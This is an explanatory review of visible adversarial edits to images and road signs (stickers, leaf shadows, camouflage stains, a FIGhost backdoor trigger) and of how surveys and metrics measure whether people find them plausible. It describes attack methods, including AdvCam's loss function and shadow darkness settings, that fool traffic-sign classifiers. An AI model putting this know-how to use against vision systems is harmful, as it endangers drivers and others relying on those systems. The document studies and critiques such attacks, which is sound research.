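# Visible adversarial edits that look plausible: how their plausibility to human observers is measured

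## What it means for a visible adversarial edit to look logical

A visible adversarial edit is a change to a photograph or physical scene that people can see and that causes a computer-vision model to give a wrong answer. Examples include a repainted car door, a wall in a new colour, a sticker on a road sign or a word on a shop front. The person who makes the edit counts on others finding it ordinary, so it should look logical, in the loose sense that such a thing could well be there. Papers that propose these edits usually say that people do find them ordinary, and some support this with a survey, a formula or a rating by another AI model. How well this evidence supports the claim depends on what the raters or formulas measured. The usual words for an ordinary-looking edit ("natural", "imperceptible", "stealthy", "realistic") also do not always mean the same thing.

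### Small changes and the norm bound

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list and a confidence in that label. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, typically three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Someone who knows the inside of the network can calculate which numbers to raise or lower to make a wrong label more likely. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a faint pattern is added to a photograph of a panda and the classifier labels the result a gibbon. The change to each number is smaller than one step of the scale, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store it.

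An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Elsayed and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, as does *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Neither definition requires the change to be invisible. The model under attack is called the victim model. The attack success rate is the share of edited inputs on which the victim model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted, or any wrong answer if the attacker specified none.

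Much of the research has nevertheless kept the change small, by means of a norm bound. Write x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the list of changes. The attacker then looks for the δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε.

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y, and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change. The subscript p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single entry, with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and with p = 0 it is the number of altered entries. The limit ε is the largest size allowed.

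Such a bound is appealing largely because a computer can check it instantly, but it approximates human perception poorly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one under any of these measures. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also differ greatly in how damaged they look.

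### Observers who never saw the original

A norm bound compares the edited picture with its original, but a driver who passes a sign has no original to compare it with. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on misleading models by relighting photographs, draws the usual conclusion that when viewers have no original, an image can stay inconspicuous even if the attacker doesn't strictly limit the changes. An adversarial example with no norm bound on its pixel changes is called an unrestricted adversarial example.

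Attackers also have a technical reason to drop the bound. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) note in *SCOOTER* that unrestricted edits get around defences built for bounded ones. In an early example, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018, *Semantic Adversarial Examples*) shifted the hue and colourfulness of every pixel in a photograph by the same amount and left the brightness alone. A standard network's accuracy on small test photographs fell from 93.6% to 5.7% when they were recoloured this way. A network hardened against bounded changes reached only about 8% on the recoloured photographs.

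Gilmer and colleagues asked who will see the input and whether the attacker needs to care, and they sorted attackers by what they are free to do. An attacker restricted to *indistinguishable perturbations* starts from a given picture and may make only changes that nobody can detect. With *content-preserving perturbations*, the attacker also starts from a given picture but may change it in any way that keeps its content. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or reframes it to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers notice but don't mind, because they are on the pirate's side. An attacker who needs a *non-suspicious input* doesn't have to start from a given picture and may build anything that a person would take for a real input, such as a disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards patrol the area. A spammer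 has even more freedom, since the message only has to carry its advertisement, and a thief alone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

They could find no convincing real case in which an attacker needed the edited input to be indistinguishable from the original. The adversarial stop sign is perhaps the most common motivating example in the field, but they note that anyone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. A knocked-down sign would also look plausible, because signs sometimes blow over in the wind.

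By this argument, looking ordinary helps an attacker only when someone who might intervene is watching. It then offers the benefits that Gilmer and colleagues grant to less distinguishable attacks, which are better deniability and more time before discovery. The argument also shows that the edits discussed here must meet two conditions. A doctored stop sign must still look like a stop sign to people (content preservation) and must not raise alarm (the non-suspicious condition), whereas the boxing stream meets only the first condition.

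### What two contests asked of their judges

In September 2018 two of the organisers of a public contest wrote, in Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, that real adversaries often do not have to keep to small modifications. The proposed rules appear in Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers may submit any image whatever, and a single confident error breaks the defence. At least three human judges must agree that the image definitely contains the one thing and definitely not the other. The object must fill at least half of the picture, be complete and unobstructed, and be a real bird or bicycle, although a photorealistic rendering will do. (These remained the rules of a proposal for some time: the contest's code repository,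 *unrestricted adversarial examples*, describes a warm-up as under way and the main phase as still to come.)

These criteria concern only the label. Judges do not have to say whether the picture looks edited or whether the object belongs in the scene, so a complete, sharply rendered bicycle floating in front of the moon would meet them.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later competition that also scored image quality. Five people saw each edited photograph together with its original. They decided by majority vote whether the edit had preserved the meaning, and each rated the quality on a scale from practically identical to the original down to barely recognisable. The quality score was the average of their five ratings. Because the judges compared each edit with its original, this scoring favoured edits that stayed close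 to it. Although the contest set no norm limit on edits, the winning team searched for the smallest pixel change, measured by the p = ∞ norm, that would still mislead the model.

Fazlija and colleagues cite both contests for an informal understanding of unrestricted adversarial examples, which includes that a person who sees only the edited image should not think it has been modified. This requirement is reasonable, but neither contest tested it. The 2018 rules do not include it, and the 2021 raters did not see the edited image on its own.

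### The SCOOTER definition

SCOOTER, the protocol of Fazlija and colleagues for testing edits on human raters, replaces the informal understanding with a definition. Let x be an original image with exactly one correct label, which the victim model f gives correctly. Let x′ be the edited version, made by a transformation without a norm bound on the pixels. P_H(y | x) stands for how often human annotators give the label y to image x, and R_H(x) for a human rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets these conditions:

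- Same human label: argmax_y P_H(y | x) = argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The label that most people choose is the same before and after the edit.
- Model error: f(x′) ≠ argmax_y P_H(y | x′). The model's label differs from the one people choose.
- Rating within a tolerance: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ. The average rating of edited images lies no further than Δ from the average rating of real ones.

The study tested six attacks on 346 people. Ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Δ is 0.2.

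The rating condition compares edits with the photographs they came from rather than with an ideal photograph, so an edit of a grainy old snapshot may be grainy too. But the condition works on averages. Suppose that real photographs average 0.9, that fourteen of every fifteen edits also average 0.9, and that all raters call the remaining one definitely modified. The edits then average about 0.71, and the gap of 0.19 falls within the tolerance. Sampling error aside, an attack can pass with one obvious fake in fifteen. The condition therefore describes a batch of edits better than it describes any single x′, although the definition is worded for the single case.

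The raters judge whether somebody has modified the image, which is different from judging whether the thing in the image is plausible. If someone tapes a printed square of coloured noise to a stop sign and photographs it, a careful rater should call the unmodified photograph definitely real, yet hardly anyone would think that the square belongs on the sign. If someone applies a heavy orange filter to a holiday picture of a beach, raters will correctly say that the picture was modified, but nobody will find anything wrong with the beach. The rating condition can therefore pass an implausible edit and fail a plausible one. The two questions are fairly close for photographs recoloured on a computer, because an impossible colour is the main thing that could reveal the edit, but the answers can differ for painted cars and taped signs.

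### Four properties of one road sign

Plausibility, as distinct from perceived modification, is how much a visible edit looks to a person like it belongs in the scene. It has three parts. *Realism* means that the edit shows no visual signs of manipulation, such as wrong lighting, smeared texture or impossible colour. *Contextual fit* means that a person would expect a thing of this kind, size and position in this scene. *Absence of suspicion* means that the observer does not believe anyone altered the image or the scene on purpose. The *preserved label* is a separate requirement. People must still recognise the object for what it is, or the image is not an adversarial example.

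Papers sometimes conflate preserving an image's label with making it look natural, even from one paragraph to the next. Hosseini and Poovendran require that Ω(x*) = Ω(x), where Ω is human vision and x* is the edited image, and explain this as requiring that the meaning survive. This condition covers only the preserved label. They also call their images smooth and natural-looking, though they concede that a strong shift in colourfulness makes a picture look less like a natural photograph, and their experiments measure the accuracy of models. Seven years later, Yang and colleagues use nearly the same formula and also claim in the surrounding text that their images look natural.

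An edit to a road sign can have some of these properties and lack another. Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted pictures of leaves onto photographs of signs, covering between a tenth and a half of the sign. One maple leaf made a small classifier label a stop sign "pedestrian crossing" with 59% confidence. People can still recognise a stop sign under a large leaf by its colour and eight sides, but on a speed-limit sign the same leaf could hide a digit. The leaf would look real, suit the season and raise no suspicion of sabotage, but the sign would lose its label. Since the driver could no longer read the sign either, the car's mistake would not count as adversarial.

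An edit that imitates a leaf's shadow can look unrealistic but still make sense in the scene. If the shadow is too dark for an overcast day, people can still read the sign and still expect shadows near a tree, and they may well blame a cheap camera for the oddity. Attackers have a reason to make shadows too dark, because darker shadows mislead the model more often. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened a triangle on pictures of signs. To choose a realistic darkness, they measured 400 photographs that contained shadows and found that the lightness inside a shadow averaged 43% of the lightness outside it. At that value, their attack success rate on American signs was 98.23%. It rose to 100% when the shadow kept only 20% of the lightness, and fell to 72.71% when it kept 70%. They used triangles because more complex outlines would mislead the model more often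 but look unnatural.

A real leaf on a sign in an unedited photograph still lacks contextual fit if the sign stands in a treeless desert, because an observer would wonder how the leaf got there.

Graffiti and stickers are physically real and common on city signs, and they can leave the sign readable, but they fail on absence of suspicion because everybody knows that a person put them there. This is Etim's main argument for leaves, which offer the attacker a "plausible deniability" that stickers lack. However, people can know that a mark is deliberate without being alarmed by it. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of adversarial lines that people can draw by hand, concedes that the lines are obvious tampering but also argues that a driver will not look twice at a stop sign with a few graffiti marks. According to *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), even one plain black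 or white sticker in the right place can produce a wrong label with up to 90% confidence. Survey respondents could say that someone placed such a sticker deliberately and also say that it would not worry them, so the result could depend on which question they were asked.

A patch is a bounded printed or pasted pattern that carries the adversarial effect. A printed patch of noise fits its context poorly and looks suspicious, although it preserves the label and, in an unedited photograph, the realism. This makes noise patches a weak baseline, since an edit can look more plausible than they do and still look strange.

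Few studies score the properties separately, though *FIGhost* (2025) comes close. It studies backdoors, which are faults that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a chosen mark. It scores real graffiti on several criteria, including how common it is, how much it hinders recognition of the sign, where it sits and how much it covers. It then adds up the scores and bases its trigger, a red heart on the upper half of the sign, on the graffiti with the lowest total. Adding the scores loses some of the detail gained by separating them, because common graffiti that hides the lettering can get the same total as rare graffiti that does not.

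Survey answers confirm that the distinction is real. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse of a doctored sign, a poster that a car's software reads as a road sign although people should not. Its survey asked 121 people whether each image contained a real sign of the given type, and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life.

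| Image | "A real sign" | "Likely in daily life" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | not reported |
| Earlier pixel-pattern attack (SIB) | 21% | 12% |
| Earlier image-generator attack (NDD) | 26% | 18% |
| The same, with the word STOP in the picture | 68% | 63% |
| Ma and colleagues' attack (DiffSign) | 21% | 41% |

The pixel pattern and DiffSign do equally well on the label, but DiffSign scores more than three times as high on the daily-life question. The posters that carry the word STOP look the most ordinary but fail on the label, because most people took them for stop signs. Ma and colleagues did not mention malice in their daily-life question, so as not to lead the participants. That is sound practice, but the answers do not measure suspicion or separate realism from contextual fit. Most participants did not find the DiffSign images likely, and the 41% is hard to judge without a figure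 for genuine signs.

Whether people still give an edited image its original label also depends on how they view it. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people altered pictures of animals and vegetables for about 63 milliseconds each. The alterations were large enough to notice but too small to change what a person with unlimited time would see, yet in that brief viewing they influenced which of two labels people chose. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that whether observers notice an edit depends on how much time they have and whether they have a reason to search. A paid rater who has just read instructions about image manipulation has plenty of time and reason to search, while a driver has only a second or two and no such reason.

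### Ratings, metrics and rank correlation

The studies turn these judgements into numbers in a few ways. The simplest is a yes-or-no question, which yields a percentage. A rating scale, commonly with five steps, lets people grade their answer, so that mild doubt counts for less than certainty. The average of several people's ratings of one image is called its mean opinion score, and the competition of Chen and colleagues uses this kind of score for quality. Averages hide disagreement, since ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same mean, 3.4, as ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The two ratings of 1 are the important ones if the question is whether anybody would raise the alarm.

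Because human raters cost money, many papers calculate a score instead. A full-reference metric compares an image with its unedited original. The norms above can serve as crude examples. LPIPS, which Chen and colleagues used, is more refined and compares the features a neural network extracts from the two images. Full-reference metrics are hard to apply to visible edits because they measure difference from the original rather than plausibility. A wall repainted from white to a pleasant yellow is far from its original, whether or not yellow walls are normal. A no-reference metric, which is a formula or trained network that scores an image without an original, avoids this problem. But if it responds to blur, noise and compression, it may detect poor realism and still give a high score to a crisp picture of an absurd scene. Chen and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID),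 which belongs to neither type. It compares a collection of edited images with a collection of real ones and does not score individual images.

To find out whether a metric can replace people, researchers usually calculate a rank correlation. They put the same images in order twice, once by human rating and once by metric, and ask how closely the orders agree. In the common version due to Spearman, and provided there are no ties,

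ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Suppose that people rank five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 0.8.

With five images, chance alone produces a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, because eight of the 120 possible orders give such a value. Rank correlation also ignores how natural the images were rated overall. A metric that ranked the images in the same order as the human raters would score a perfect 1, even if it rated every image natural and the raters found every image fake.

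## What people notice in edited photographs

A survey finding that most people accept a painted car as ordinary is hard to judge without knowing how well people spot edits in general. Psychologists have measured this with photographs unrelated to misleading a model, and their results provide a baseline for the surveys on adversarial edits.

### Hand-made edits and 1,366 volunteers

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 online volunteers ten photographs each, five of them edited. The edits airbrushed a face (whiter teeth, no sweat), added or removed an object (a new boat on a river), distorted the geometry of a building or tree, removed or flipped a shadow, or combined all four kinds of change. The volunteers said whether they thought each photograph had been digitally altered. They had no time limit,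 and the median response time was about 30 seconds.

People correctly classified 66% of the photographs as original or edited, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 72% of the originals but only 60% of the edits. Anyone who said a photograph was edited then picked the altered part from a three-by-three grid, and a click on nearby evidence of the edit also counted as correct. People found the right area for 45% of the edits, compared with 24% expected from random clicking.

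For a second experiment, with 659 people, Nightingale took the photographs herself, which ruled out earlier retouching by strangers. Accuracy was 62%. This time everybody had to mark an area, on a grid of twelve, even if they thought the photograph was untouched. The responses to edited photographs divide roughly as follows. (The 46% and the 26% follow from the other percentages that Nightingale and colleagues report.)

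| Answer | Marked the right area | Marked a wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| "Edited" | 46% | 18% |
| "Not edited" | 10% | 26% |

So people could not locate more than a quarter of the edits they detected. Some presumably saw that something was off but could not say what. Others must have guessed, because the volunteers also called 42% of the untouched photographs edited. The 10% who located the edit although they said there was none were probably mostly lucky. 28% of the "not edited" answers came with the correct location, compared with 23% of clicks that fell on the same areas when people searched the untouched versions of the photographs.

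People detect edits about as well as they locate them once both scores are corrected for guessing, at about 40% for detection and 43% for location. This correction takes the 42% false alarm rate as the guessing rate for detection. Nightingale and colleagues conclude that people are better at locating edits, since location beat chance by at least 33 percentage points and detection by only 12. But that comparison favours location, which could beat chance by up to 77 points, while detection, with a chance level of 50%, could beat it by only 50.

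They had also expected people to catch physically impossible edits, such as shadows that imply two suns, more often than possible ones, such as whiter teeth. People did so in the first experiment, but in the second they detected and located added or removed objects more often than bent geometry or wrong shadows, even though an added object, such as a boat on a river, can be physically possible.

The amount of change was a better predictor. Nightingale and colleagues measured it with Delta-E, a full-reference metric. Delta-E is the average distance between corresponding pixels of the original and the edit, where each pixel has one value for lightness and two for colour. Across the 30 edited photographs in the second experiment, Delta-E had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of people who detected the edit. In the first experiment, which used compressed images from the web, the correlation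 was 0.34 and could have been due to chance.

This is a little surprising, because nobody saw an edit together with its original. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that people compare a picture with how they expect such a scene to look, and that a larger change creates a larger mismatch. This explanation may well hold for bent bridges, but not for a wall repainted in an ordinary colour. They consider the metric more useful for local changes than for a filter over the whole picture.

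Nightingale, Wade and colleagues followed this up with seven experiments in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019). People were better at detecting larger errors, but detection remained poor. A wrong shadow makes a picture less realistic, yet most viewers don't notice it. Ratings of realism therefore reflect only the errors people notice, which may be a small part of those in the picture.

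None of this tests contextual fit. "Implausible" in the 2017 experiments means physically impossible, and the edits were not designed to put objects in scenes where they don't belong.

### Edits made by image generators

Nightingale made her edits by hand, but image generators can now fill a marked region of a photograph according to a written instruction, which is known as inpainting. In *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) gave 42 people a set of 1,000 photographs, half of them inpainted, in batches of 20. The participants had to detect the edits and draw a box around whatever looked manipulated. Their accuracy was 67% in the results table and 69% in the text, about the same as in Nightingale's 2017 study. Their boxes matched the edited regions poorly, with an average overlap of 0.15 (the shared area divided by the combined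 area). Two boxes of equal size score about that when a quarter of each lies inside the other.

Accuracy also varied widely between edits. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had used a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to sort the edits by how deceptive they looked. People correctly identified about 74% of the edits in the least deceptive group and 35% in the most deceptive one, and took the rest for genuine photographs.

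In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested 153 people, who were right about 63.8% of photographs inpainted in the standard way, again very close to the 2017 results. The inpainting models in this study date from 2022 and 2023, so this similarity is not enough to conclude that generators are no better than a psychologist using editing software.

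Newer generators fool people more often. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people to judge whether photographs typical of small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, were real. The fakes were entirely generated, not edited. Accuracy was 64.8% overall, but 48.5% and 51.0% for the two strongest generators, which is no better than chance. Training may not help much. According to *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, experienced researchers could not reliably tell authentic laboratory images from AI-manipulated ones.

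If a survey finds that people cannot tell an adversarial edit from a photograph, this may be entirely because the edit was made with a current generator. To show that the attack itself preserves plausibility, the survey would also have to include edits from the same generator that do not mislead any model.

Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, added the variable that the 2017 experiments lacked. Deng showed 59 people 60 photographs each, either untouched or with one object replaced by an AI-generated one. The replacement was small (5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and it either suited the scene or did not. In one photograph, for example, the generator replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, or a bed with an ottoman or a surfboard. Participants judged whether AI had modified each image while their webcams recorded roughly where they looked.

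Large edits received about 60% of the viewing time and small ones about 16%, but small edits attracted more gaze relative to their area. Whether the object suited the scene had no measurable effect on gaze relative to area, but an unsuitable object roughly doubled the odds that a participant judged correctly. Deng concludes that an edit's size determines whether people look at it, while plausibility determines whether they recognise it as fake.

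The evidence for this is decent but not strong, because webcam eye tracking is coarse and there were only 59 participants. When a person's gaze lands on the edit and they still call the picture unmodified, Deng counts this as a "look-but-fail-to-see" error. That name fits when a toaster replaces a dog, but a participant who looked at the cat may have seen it fully and had no reason to doubt it.

Deng's result need not conflict with the earlier finding that physical plausibility hardly mattered. A viewer has to work out where the light comes from to spot an impossible shadow, but only has to recognise a toaster to know that it is out of place.

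Programs that search for edits have a similar weakness. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, used generators to replace the same object in a photograph twice, once with something ordinary and once with something absurd. Nine programs then tried to mark the edited region in photographs from three collections, and they did worse on the ordinary replacement in 26 of the 27 comparisons. These results are about programs, but the paired design would suit human studies too, because it keeps the photograph, the object and the generator constant and varies only how well the replacement fits the scene.

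### Wrong object or wrong place

The toaster is wrong because of what it is. An object can also be wrong because of where it is, and perception researchers have studied the difference since long before image generators. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, described five relations between an object and its scene and illustrated how a fire hydrant could violate each:

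- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition: the building behind it shows through.
- Probability: it stands in a kitchen.
- Position: it stands in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: it is larger than a building.

A viewer can judge support and interposition from the layout of surfaces, more or less without knowing what the object is. To judge probability, position and size, the viewer has to recognise the object, for example as a hydrant.

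In their first experiment, people read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, and decided whether the object at a marked location was the one named. They were slower and less accurate when the object violated any relation except interposition, and several violations at once generally worsened their performance further. A hydrant in a kitchen was no harder to recognise than one on a mailbox. A violation did not make other objects in the same scene harder to recognise. If that holds for road signs, a strange sticker near a sign should not make the sign harder to read.

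Võ and Henderson (2009), in *Does gravity matter?*, repeat an objection to this design. A person who is unsure after such a short glimpse may answer "no" because hydrants do not belong in kitchens, in which case the errors reflect guessing rather than seeing. Their study recorded eye movements, which do not depend on an answer. They gave 24 students 15 seconds to memorise each of 20 computer-rendered scenes. In one scene, a pot or a printer sat on a kitchen stove or hovered above it.

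Neither the printer nor the floating pot drew the students' first eye movements, but once students looked at such an object, they looked at it longer than at an ordinary one. In a second experiment, in which people searched for a named object, such objects again did not attract early looks.

Researchers still dispute whether odd objects attract the eye from a distance. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of eye-movement research, describes decades of mixed results. In *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, observers first looked at an out-of-place object after an average of 5.03 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot), and at a suitable one after 5.97. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is only about one fixation. Studies that use gaze to measure plausibility, such as a later one of painted cars, should probably give more weight to how long people look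 at an edit than to how soon they look at it.

The terms in this literature can mislead because researchers use them differently. Biederman and colleagues call an object in the wrong position a semantic violation, while some later researchers call it syntactic, as *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception* explains. The same paper cites recordings of brain activity in which a wrong object and a wrong position produced different electrical responses, so the two kinds of violation differ in more than name.

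Contextual fit can be split into three judgements that a survey could collect separately: whether this kind of object belongs in the scene, whether it belongs in that spot, and whether it is a normal size. For example, Etim pasted a maple leaf onto road signs. In a treeless desert, the leaf would be the wrong kind of object. Next to a maple, it would be the right kind, but a dry leaf lying flat against the middle of an upright metal sign would still be in the wrong place, because nothing holds it there. A leaf as wide as a dinner table would be the wrong size. A floating or see-through object usually points to careless pasting, which is a failure of realism rather than contextual fit.

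Ma and colleagues asked survey respondents whether an image was likely to appear in daily life, and a respondent could have said no for any of these reasons. Defending an edit on the grounds that graffiti or leaves are common on signs addresses only the kind of object. The edit could still look implausible for other reasons, including its position. In the experiment by Biederman and colleagues, a wrong place did as much harm as a wrong scene.

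### Noise hidden in busy regions

People can also miss an edit because of the surface it lies on. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) worked with pixel noise rather than visible objects. Noise that makes a model confidently wrong often becomes visible to people, especially in uniform areas such as a clear sky, so the researchers confined it to regions with a lot of local detail. They found these regions by calculating the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is low where the values are similar and high where they vary.

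They then showed 35 people 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each. Each of 80 photographs appeared once with an identical copy, once with a version containing ordinary adversarial noise, and once with a version containing the confined noise. For each pair, participants clicked "Identical" or "Different".

Participants clicked "Identical" much more often for the confined noise than for the ordinary noise, a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. The share of "Identical" answers was significantly above one half for confined noise and close to 100% for pictures that really were identical.

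In one of Göpfert and colleagues' tests, people clicked "Identical" significantly less often for hidden edits than for truly identical pairs, so they must have noticed some of the edits. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive the hidden edits as different from the originals. The study does show that busy regions make noise much harder to see.

The study also shows less about attention than Göpfert and colleagues suggest. They expected noise in busy regions to disturb the normal path of the eyes less than ordinary noise does, and they write that the study confirmed this, but they recorded clicks, not eye movements. People may never have looked at the noise, or they may have looked straight at it and been unable to distinguish it from the detail around it. Deng's results suggest that these are separate failures that would need different remedies.

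The participants could see the original and knew they were looking for differences, so this was a demanding test for the edits. However, it measured only whether people noticed a difference, and a person could click "Different" without thinking that anything looked odd.

### Warned observers and passers-by

A driver who passes a stop sign with a sticker on it may not notice the sticker. She may notice that the sign looks unusual without being able to say where. She may see the sticker clearly and find it normal, or find it odd but assume a teenager put it there. She is suspicious in the sense that matters to an attacker only if she thinks somebody wanted to interfere with the sign. A same-or-different button, a grid, a question about daily life and a question about manipulation each record a different one of these responses, so a result for one cannot be used as a result for another.

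The instructions matter as much as the question. In Nightingale and colleagues' first experiment, people called 28% of the untouched photographs edited. In the second, where everyone had to search for an edit, they called 42% edited. The researchers suggest that the compulsory search may have made people look more carefully, noting that the mean viewing time rose by 14 seconds. But the median fell by six seconds, so a few very slow answers probably account for the rise. It seems more likely that the search made people more suspicious, although the photographs also differed between the two experiments.

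Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell edits from originals from the readiness to say "edited". It measures the ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of edited photographs that people call edited, F is the share of untouched photographs that they call edited, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. In the second experiment H was 65%, F was 42% and d′ was 0.56.

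People walking down a street suspect far less than 42% of what they see. Suppose that a passer-by has the same ability as the participants in the experiment but suspects only 1% of ordinary scenes. Then z(F) is −2.33 and z(H) is −1.77, so the passer-by would catch about 4% of edits (H), compared with 65% in the experiment. This calculation assumes that ability stays the same on the street. It may well be lower there, because people do not have half a minute to study each scene.

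Direct evidence supports this. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment in which telling people to expect synthetic faces changed their eye movements more consistently than whether the faces were actually synthetic. In *Language experience may modulate attentional disengagement to scene grammar inconsistencies during free-viewing*, out-of-place objects held the gaze of people looking around freely but did not distract people searching for a target. Drivers are usually searching for a target. Deng also cites two well-known demonstrations with gorillas. In one, about half of the observers doing a counting task missed a person in a gorilla suit. In the other, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in them.

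If people who have been warned about edits still find one ordinary, passers-by very probably will too, but an edit that fails with warned raters might still seem ordinary to passers-by. A warning can even improve an attack's measured plausibility. SCOOTER compares the average rating of edits with that of real photographs, and the gap may shrink if the instructions make raters distrust the real photographs as well. To learn what a passer-by would think, a study would have to ask people what they saw in the scene before mentioning edits.

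## Camouflaged signs and natural-looking patches: the early surveys

Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups built attacks meant to look ordinary and asked people whether they did. Most of these surveys were small, and nearly every one had a differently worded question. Later studies improved on them, mainly by adding genuine images for comparison.

### How AdvCam makes a stain

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) presented AdvCam, a method that makes an adversarial change look like a stain, snow or discolouration. A camera does not reliably pick up tiny pixel changes on a printed object, so an attack on a physical sign needs large ones, which usually look like garish noise. They therefore specified what the change should resemble instead of limiting its size.

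The attacker chooses a photograph x, a region of it to alter, and a second picture that serves as the style reference, for example one of a stained surface. A program then searches for the edited image x′ with the lowest value of

L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + λ · L_adv.

- L_s, the style term, compares the texture of x′ with that of the reference. A neural network first records which visual features occur where in each picture. For each picture, the program then works out how strongly the features occur together (a table called the Gram matrix) and discards their positions. L_s is the squared difference between the two tables, so it responds to texture and ignores layout.
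- L_c, the content term, is the squared difference between the deeper network features of x′ and those of the original x. It grows when the object starts to lose its recognisable form.
- L_m, the smoothness term, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises grain.
- L_adv, the adversarial term, falls as the victim model grows more confident in the wrong label that the attacker wants.

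The weight λ sets the importance of fooling the model relative to the image's appearance. For their survey images, Duan and colleagues raised λ in steps until the attack succeeded, so they sacrificed little more of the appearance than the attack required.

The content term preserves the label, and the style and smoothness terms help with realism, but nothing in the formula measures whether the change fits its context. The attacker picks the reference image, so the program would put snow on a sign even in August. Some of the most convincing examples depend heavily on where the attacker placed the change. In one, the change is in a price tag in a photograph of a revolver, which the classifier then labels toilet tissue. In another, it is in posters on the wall behind a parked minivan, which the classifier labels a traffic light.

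### "Natural and realistic"

For the survey, Duan and colleagues took 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and attacked each in three ways: with AdvCam, with an ordinary circular patch, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that adds noise within a norm bound. They discarded the attacks that failed, then recruited 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw the images one at a time in random order and called each either "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They gave 1,953 answers, about 15 per person.

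| Attack | Successful edits out of 150 | "Natural and realistic" |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |
| PGD (norm-bounded noise) | 132 | 77.3% |
| Ordinary patch | 101 | 19.0% |

The gap between AdvCam and the ordinary patch is too large to be due to chance, but the 3.4-point gap between AdvCam and PGD could easily be. Duan and colleagues give margins of about 1.5 points, which match one standard error for this number of answers. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from AdvCam being about one point worse than PGD to almost eight points better. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because answers from the same person are not independent. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD's small noise, and the figures support that.

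The figures provide little evidence about stains or snow, because the survey included almost no examples of either. Its photographs showed dustbins, backpacks, cannons, jerseys and mailboxes, and the style reference was a random second photograph from the same category. A mailbox therefore took on the texture of another mailbox, which is much easier to make plausible than a stain that has to look accidental. The participants also didn't rate any of the patterns that Duan and colleagues printed and rephotographed. Duan and colleagues write that the patterns on their stained street signs "can hardly be detected by human observers", but this is their own impression. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, later had people rate AdvCam on cars.

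The two answers are also awkwardly worded because they combine "realistic" and "natural", which can differ. A sharp photograph of something bizarre is realistic but not natural, and a blurry snapshot of a dustbin is perhaps natural but not realistic. Participants still had to choose an answer for such images, and we can't tell from the percentages which word they based their choice on.

### The missing photographs

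Participants judged only adversarial versions of the 150 photographs, so there is no figure for the originals to compare with the 80.7%.

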